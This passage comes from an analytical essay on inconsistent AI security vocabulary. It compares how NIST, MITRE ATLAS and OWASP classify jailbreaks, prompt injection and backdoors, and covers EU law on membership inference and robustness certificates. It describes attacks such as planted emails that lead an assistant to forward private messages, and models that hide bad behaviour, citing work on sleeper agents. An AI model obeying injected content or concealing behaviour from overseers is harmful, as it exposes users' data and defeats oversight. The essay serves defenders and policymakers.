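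But there is no public record of what Bessent or the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, believed. They could have understood that the jailbreak was narrow and still worried that, within days, three ordinary words had bypassed safeguards advertised as strong. Nolan also reports motives unrelated to vocabulary, including hostility towards Anthropic after its dispute with the Pentagon and unease in national security agencies as more companies gained access to Mythos. The claim of a misunderstanding comes from Anthropic, which had lost its best products and was preparing to sell shares. Moussouris is an outsider with long experience in security, but she saw the report because Anthropic showed it to her.

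A better word might not have helped much, because people in the industry had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. Based on the company's evidence, "fix this code" would score low on added capability but high on how easily others can find it, since any programmer might type those words without intending a jailbreak. An official who considered only how easy the jailbreak was would therefore have been much more alarmed than one who considered what it added.

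### Membership inference and anonymity

European data protection law does not apply to anonymous information, so a developer has an incentive to claim that a model trained on personal data is anonymous. In 2024 the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, when such a claim would be justified. The board answered that December in Opinion 28/2024.

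The board considers a model anonymous only if the probability is "insignificant" both that anyone could extract personal data about the people whose records trained it and that a user could obtain such data through queries, even by accident. An authority has to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

The opinion lists several kinds of evidence that an authority may examine. One is testing against membership inference and against attacks that reconstruct training data or make a model repeat it. The opinion warns that passing tests against well-known attacks "can only be evidence of the resistance to those attacks", which is the same limit that Carlini and colleagues set on their own experiments. It also tells authorities to look at how the developer chose and cleaned the data, how it trained the model and what it documented.

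Resistance to membership inference would be much stronger evidence if someone proved it. With differential privacy at $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a negligible $\delta$, no attack with a 1% false positive rate could identify more than about 1.1% of members, so the attacker would learn almost nothing about any one record. But the law protects people, and one person may appear in many records. If someone appears in 50 of them, the limit for all 50 together is $\varepsilon=5$, and the guarantee then allows a true positive rate of up to

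$$1-e^{-5}(1-0.01)\approx 99.3\%.$$

A developer could therefore prove that each record is well protected but show very little about how well a person who posts often is protected. To be useful to a data protection authority, the proof has to treat all the data about one person as a single unit.

The legal question is also narrower than the mathematical one in some respects, because the law considers the cost and time an attack would take. Hayes and colleagues trained thousands of models to run their attack. An authority might reasonably decide that nobody would do this to find out whether a public web page was in a training set. It might decide differently about a hospital's model, where membership alone could reveal that a person had a disease. Neither a successful attack nor a failed one is therefore enough to determine whether a model is personal data or anonymous.

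In practice, mistakes are most likely to come from relying on averages. The opinion does not set a false positive rate at which developers must report results or define "insignificant" with a number. A developer could submit an average accuracy close to 50% for a model that completely exposes a few people, and an official who didn't know the research might accept it. The opinion does not rule out this mistake, but nothing in it suggests that the board made it. National authorities still have to decide each case, using the opinion as guidance.

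### Robustness and certificates in the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those companies use to choose whom to hire, to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Unlike researchers who certify robustness, the Act uses the word to mean coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies inside the system or around it. The Act treats adversarial examples as a cybersecurity matter, in a separate paragraph on attacks that also covers poisoned training data.

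A company with a certificate of robustness against adversarial examples therefore has evidence for the Act's cybersecurity requirement, but may have almost none for its robustness requirement. For example, if an airport uses a high-risk system to recognise faces, a smoothing certificate could prove that no pixel changes below a certain total size will alter a particular match. A fogged camera lens would change the image by far more than that, so the certificate would not apply. Under the Act, the fogging is a robustness problem, but a machine learning researcher would take "certified robust" to refer to the small pixel changes.

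The Act's own certificates are of the older kind, in which an authorised body examines a system and approves it. They are also rarer than a buyer might expect. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, the company checks its own compliance and signs a declaration, and no outside body issues a certificate. When one does, the two kinds of certificate have little in common:

| | Mathematical robustness certificate | Certificate under the AI Act |
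|---|---|---|
| Who or what produces it | A program | An authorised "notified body" |
| What it covers | Usually one prediction by one model | A high-risk system, or how its maker manages quality |
| What it states | No change below a given size alters the answer | The Act's requirements are met |
| How long it lasts | As long as the model and the input stay the same | Up to four or five years, with possible renewal |
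| How it can end | Someone changes the model or finds an error in the calculation | It expires, or the body suspends or withdraws it |

An inspector can consider many things that a robustness proof leaves out, such as who may change the training data or what staff do when the system fails. But the inspector has to judge what is "appropriate", and so can be wrong in ways that a proof cannot. Article 15 does not specify how large a radius would be appropriate, or for what share of inputs. A figure such as Cohen and colleagues' certified accuracy of 37% might be useful evidence in an application for approval, but it would not be enough to determine whether the system complied.

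Under Article 42 of the Act, authorities presume that a system with a certificate from a recognised EU cybersecurity scheme meets Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, but only as far as the certificate covers them. The first scheme that the EU adopted under its cybersecurity law is based on the Common Criteria. A Common Criteria certificate depends on the threats named in the manufacturer's document, as in the Windows 2000 case. If that document deals with passwords and software updates but not with altered images, the certificate should create no presumption about adversarial examples. Article 42's limit prevents that presumption as long as the people applying it check what the certificate covers.

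American guidance could lead readers to the opposite mistake. CISA cites Rice's theorem to argue that nobody can prove anything non-trivial about computer programs "in general ahead of time". The theorem means that no single method can correctly decide such a property for every possible program. It is still possible to prove a property of one particular program, as a robustness certifier does when it succeeds. The words "in general" make CISA's sentence defensible, but an official who missed them could dismiss a valid proof as impossible. CISA used the theorem to argue that ordinary software is unpredictable too, and there is no evidence that anyone has rejected a certificate because of it.

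Article 15 became EU law in August 2024, but under the Act as adopted it does not apply to most high-risk systems until August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to no later than December 2027 for uses the Act lists and August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU laws already regulate. A supplier needs to know which date governs its system before telling a customer that Article 15 applies.

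## Attempts to fix the vocabulary

Shared definitions would prevent conflicts like the one between CISA and Executive Order 14110 over what counts as red teaming. In March 2025 the standards agency NIST published *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which classifies attacks and includes a long glossary. It is voluntary guidance intended to give machine learning researchers and security specialists a common language.

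### How NIST sorts attacks

The taxonomy classifies an attack by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. Three of the goals come from ordinary computer security. An attacker may want to stop other people from using the system (an availability breakdown), make it produce the outputs the attacker wants (an integrity violation), or learn something restricted (a privacy compromise). For generative AI, the taxonomy adds a fourth goal, misuse enablement, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on what the system may do.

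Two attacks from earlier sections would look like this:

| | Sticker that makes a model misread a stop sign | Email that makes an assistant forward private messages |
|---|---|---|
| Type of system | Predictive | Generative |
| Stage | Training, then use | Use |
| Goal | Integrity violation | Privacy compromise |
| What the attacker controls | Training data and the input | A document the model reads |
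| NIST's name | Backdoor poisoning | Indirect prompt injection |

Such a table, once filled in, provides most of a threat model when combined with what the attacker knows. It doesn't cover what counts as a breach in a test or what a pass shows, because the taxonomy sorts attacks and not test results. Vassilev and colleagues do warn that an evaluation may miss weaknesses that someone with more time, resources or luck would find. They also criticize results in the field as "routinely incomparable", because papers rely on different assumptions and methods.

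The taxonomy puts the theft of a model's weights under privacy, even if the thief learns nothing about any person. Machine learning researchers tend to do the same, but security specialists would usually call the theft a breach of confidentiality.

### The five terms in the glossary

Membership inference is the least problematic term, because the glossary defines it as Shokri and colleagues did. The glossary also calls it a privacy attack, a label that fits an attempt to learn whether a hospital patient's records were in the training data better than it fits a newspaper's attempt to prove that a company trained a model on its articles.

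The glossary takes its definition of red teaming from the revoked Executive Order 14110. It drops the order's mention of discriminatory outputs but still covers faults that occur without an attacker. The rest of the document excludes such faults, including inaccuracy, so a team could meet the glossary's definition of red teaming while looking only for faults outside the document's scope.

The glossary defines a jailbreak as a "direct prompting attack" intended to get around restrictions on a model's outputs. "Direct" means that the attacker is the system's primary user. The glossary uses a separate term, "fine-tuning circumvention", for retraining a model so that it stops refusing.

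The glossary has no entry for "backdoor" itself. It defines a "backdoor pattern" as the change to an input that triggers the hidden behaviour, and a "trojan" as a malicious change to the model, but then allows people to use the two terms interchangeably. So if an inspector reports finding no trojan, the reader can't tell whether the inspector examined the model's weights or searched for triggers. Both definitions also require an adversary, so neither covers a model that accidentally learns to hide bad behaviour, the danger that worried Hubinger and colleagues.

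Certified robustness has no entry either. The document covers it under defences, with a note that randomized smoothing typically certifies only some of the test inputs.

The taxonomy does clear up one confusion from the section on jailbreaks. In the taxonomy, an attack is "universal" if it works on a range of queries and "transferable" if it works on models other than the one it was found on. FAR.AI's universal jailbreaks fit the first definition, but Brodt and colleagues used "universal" to mean what the taxonomy calls "transferable".

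The NIST report by Vassilev and colleagues also creates a new confusion over the term "information-theoretic". In cryptography, information-theoretic security holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. The report uses the term for algorithms that can be formally proved secure under certain conditions, and it describes the backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues as "information-theoretically undetectable". The proofs for those backdoors only cover detectors with limited computing power, so a cryptographer who relied on NIST's description would think the result much stronger than it is.

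NIST also numbers its attacks, which should help because a label like NISTAML.033 (membership inference) has no everyday meaning, just as McDermott's G0034 has none. But NISTAML.018 refers to "prompt injection" in the index and to all direct prompting attacks in the main text, which treats direct prompt injection as a subset of them.

### The same events under three vocabularies

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) catalogues the techniques that attackers use against AI systems. OWASP, a non-profit foundation, publishes a list of the ten main risks to applications built on language models. Both are for defenders and define jailbreaks and prompt injection differently from NIST.

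In MITRE ATLAS, a prompt injection is a malicious prompt that makes a model act in unintended ways, whether or not it overrides anyone else's instructions. A jailbreak gets a model to produce outputs that it is supposed to withhold, and the *LLM Jailbreak* entry includes jailbreaks achieved by altering the model's weights. ATLAS also classifies jailbreaks more flexibly than Brodt and colleagues do. A jailbreak can be privilege escalation if the attacker uses it to operate the model's tools, but it can also be a way to evade defences.

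FireTail's *Prompt Injection* (2025) quotes OWASP's 2025 definition of jailbreaking as "a form of prompt injection" in which the attacker's inputs make the model disregard its safety protocols entirely. Taken literally, "entirely" would exclude many attacks that researchers call jailbreaks, because a model that gives one forbidden answer may still refuse the next request. A Japanese translation of the full entry, *LLM01:2025 プロンプトインジェクション (Prompt Injection)*, gives a practical reason to distinguish the terms. Developers can reduce prompt injection through the system prompt and the application's input handling, but to prevent jailbreaks they must also keep updating the model's training and safety mechanisms.

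If we ignore the word "entirely", the three sets of definitions classify four events as follows:

| Event | NIST, 2025 | ATLAS, July 2026 | OWASP, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user rewords a request to a model with no system prompt and gets forbidden advice | Jailbreak only | Jailbreak and prompt injection | Jailbreak and prompt injection |
| A planted email makes an assistant forward private messages | Prompt injection | Prompt injection | Prompt injection |
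| A planted web page makes an assistant write something its safety training forbids | Prompt injection only | Jailbreak and prompt injection | Jailbreak and prompt injection |
| Someone retrains a downloaded model to stop it refusing | Neither | Jailbreak only | Neither |

They agree only about the email. The last row could matter to a company that counts jailbreaks, because under ATLAS the total would include altered copies of its model that no prompt filter could have stopped.

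Companies that try to explain the difference between jailbreaking and prompt injection can get it wrong too. Pillar Security's *The Terminology Problem Causing Security Teams Real Risks* says that OWASP and ATLAS both classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. This doesn't match the July 2026 version of ATLAS, in which a jailbreak may involve no prompt.

The definitions also keep changing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that OWASP published a new edition of its list on August 4, 2026. According to the cloud company Akamai, this edition defines the attack surface for prompt injection more broadly.

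### Reporting the attacker instead of the label

A writer can also keep the familiar word and say exactly who the attacker was. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by the access they require, from those that need only an application's input box to those that need the model's weights or training data. Verma and colleagues object that earlier schemes, including ATLAS, don't describe a threat model for each type of attack.

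Their scheme shows that a defender can learn little from the word "backdoor" alone. Attacks with that word in their names can target the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces for the model, the instructions used in training, or the pre-trained model itself. A company that guarded only its training data could miss attacks on the tokenizer or the pre-trained model.

However, some of the scheme's labels are confusing. The attacks it calls "inference attacks" need access to a model's internal activity while it runs, and they don't include membership inference. The same diagram uses MIA for membership inference in one box and for model inversion, a different attack, in the next.

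Even "threat model" has two meanings. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) explains that machine learning researchers, like mathematical cryptographers, use the term for a declaration of what the attacker can do. People who run security operations use it for the result of investigating what attackers can do in practice or have done before. A machine learning researcher may declare that the attacker makes only tiny changes to an image file, but an operations team would point out that anyone with permission to write to the file can usually change it however they like. A report should therefore say whether its description of the attacker is assumed or based on observation.

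### Treating model flaws as software vulnerabilities

Spring and colleagues asked what would happen if flaws in machine learning received numbers in CVE, the catalogue that security teams use to track software vulnerabilities. The catalogue had about 140,000 entries in August 2020. Security teams act on these numbers. For example, US government rules require civilian agencies to patch known vulnerabilities, and people usually take "known" to mean listed in the national database, which accepts only flaws with a CVE number.

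Researchers first considered whether a flaw in gradient descent, a standard method for training models, should get a CVE number, the identifier used for publicly known vulnerabilities. An attacker can make classifiers trained this way give arbitrary wrong answers. The usual severity score assumes a reasonable worst case, and since such a classifier might be steering a car, the flaw scored the maximum of 10. Nobody owns gradient descent, so it was unclear who should repair it, and nobody knew how. The flaw seemed to qualify for a number under a literal reading of CVE's rules, but several of the researchers and their fellow analysts thought it was better described as a general category of weakness.

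The second case was a T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer from two publicly available person detectors. A CVE number for a particular trained model would allow more specific advice. For example, it could advise the operator to add infrared cameras, because a pattern that fools them is harder to make than a printed shirt. CVE may already have such an entry. In 2019 it listed a flaw in Face ID, which Apple fixed by improving the system's machine learning models.

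They made no strong recommendation either way, but the exercise showed where the two fields would clash. For example, security researchers usually warn a vendor before publishing a flaw, whereas machine learning researchers tended to publish attacks without warning anyone.

Later schemes have adapted the idea. Verma and colleagues mention the 2023 Avid taxonomy, which follows CVE guidelines in classifying the ways a machine learning system can fail. Anthropic's 2026 proposal for scoring jailbreaks avoids the problem with the severity score by measuring both how much an attack adds to what existing tools can do and how bad the worst case would be.

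### One claim, rewritten

Suppose a company writes, "The model was extensively red-teamed and is robust to jailbreaks." It could answer the five questions from the first section instead. All the numbers here are invented:

> In March, twelve paid testers with experience of jailbreaking spent 40 hours each attacking version 2.1. They used the chat window, as any customer can. They knew which filters were running and could revise each attempt after seeing the reply. We were testing the safeguard meant to stop the model from helping people make chemical weapons. We chose 50 requests that the model should refuse, and counted a breach if two chemists agreed that a reply contained a correct and necessary step. The testers made 9,600 attempts, of which 8 succeeded, breaching 3 of the 50 requests. We have blocked those 8 prompts but have not repeated the test, and we expect other attackers could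 find more. We also read the replies in 600 randomly chosen customer chats and found no breach, so we are 95% confident that the rate in such chats is below 0.5%. We did not test planted web pages, altered copies of the model or our own network.

The rewritten sentence keeps "red-teamed" and lets readers decide for themselves whether 480 hours is extensive. It drops "robust to jailbreaks" because the testers jailbroke the model, which the original sentence left out. It also gives both true figures, 0.08% of attempts and 6% of requests, so the company can't quote only the more flattering one.

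A security team might still ask why the company chose these attackers. The company could add that every jailbreak reported to it in the past year came through the chat window (also invented). Its threat model would then be based partly on observed attacks.

No company should promise that a model resists every jailbreak. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of behaving in an undesired way, some prompt can trigger that behaviour.

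The rewritten claim is much longer than the original, which is fine in a system card (the document a developer publishes about a new model) but not in a headline. A headline could use "Testers got chemical weapons help on 3 of 50 requests in 480 hours", which is still more informative than "robust".

### The case against policing words

Words change meaning in every field, and "red team" had already changed meaning in security before machine learning researchers adopted it. CVE has no strict definition of "vulnerability". Under the rules that Spring and colleagues quote, anything a product's owner considers a vulnerability is one, even if others disagree. The rules are loose so that different industries, legal regimes and cultures can use them. This works because each CVE number refers to a particular flaw, which people can discuss without agreeing on what counts as a vulnerability.

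Renaming is also difficult. In 2020, Spring and colleagues replaced "white box" and "black box" with "full-access" and "query-access", which they considered more descriptive and less divisive. NIST's taxonomy still used "white-box" and "black-box" five years later.

Borrowing a term can also introduce researchers to the people and methods of the field it came from. Spring and colleagues hoped that CVE numbers would create a "trading zone", where two communities can exchange useful things without fully sharing an outlook. Machine learning researchers might learn, for instance, how operations teams manage a flaw that nobody can repair by keeping the vulnerable service off the public internet. But researchers sometimes adopt a term without its methods, as the Software Engineering Institute found when it compared papers on AI and cyber red teaming.

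A fixed definition can also hold back a young practice, or go out of date as quickly as Inie and colleagues' definition of red teaming did. ATLAS had 14 broad categories of attacker behaviour at the end of 2023 and 16 by July 2026. In November 2025 it added a type of prompt injection that stays inactive until a user's action or a system event triggers it. A contract that fixed the 2023 definitions would have left out this type. NIST presents its definitions as a starting point and intends to update them. It has already noted one error in Vassilev and colleagues' document for a future revision.

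There are good reasons not to forbid words, but claims should still be specific. A researcher who is unsure what a paper means by "jailbreak" can look up its criterion, but an official who has to respond to a reported jailbreak within a day may have only the word. Writers can help such readers by stating the attacker and the criterion, whichever term they use. They should be most careful with words that imply a result, such as "robust" or "secure". "Red-teamed" only means that someone ran a test, so a reader still has a reason to ask how it went.

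### Have the standards changed what people write?

Official bodies borrow definitions from one another, as NIST did from the executive order and CISA did from NIST. Security companies also cite the OWASP and ATLAS catalogues. Pillar Security, for example, gives both catalogues' numbers for jailbreaking.

Researchers have not settled on one usage. Two papers published in 2026, one by Brodt and colleagues and one by Damianakis and Psounis, disagree about what a jailbreak is, even though NIST's taxonomy was already out. Advice to report threat models has also been slow to take effect. Carlini and colleagues recommended it in 2019, and six years later Vassilev and colleagues were still complaining that results could not be compared. The standards may have influenced other papers, but these few examples can't show how many.

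A better test would be to compare how many papers and system cards answered each of the five questions before and after March 2025. Even a clear improvement might not be due to NIST, because the EU's requirement to document adversarial testing took effect that August and California's law followed in January 2026.
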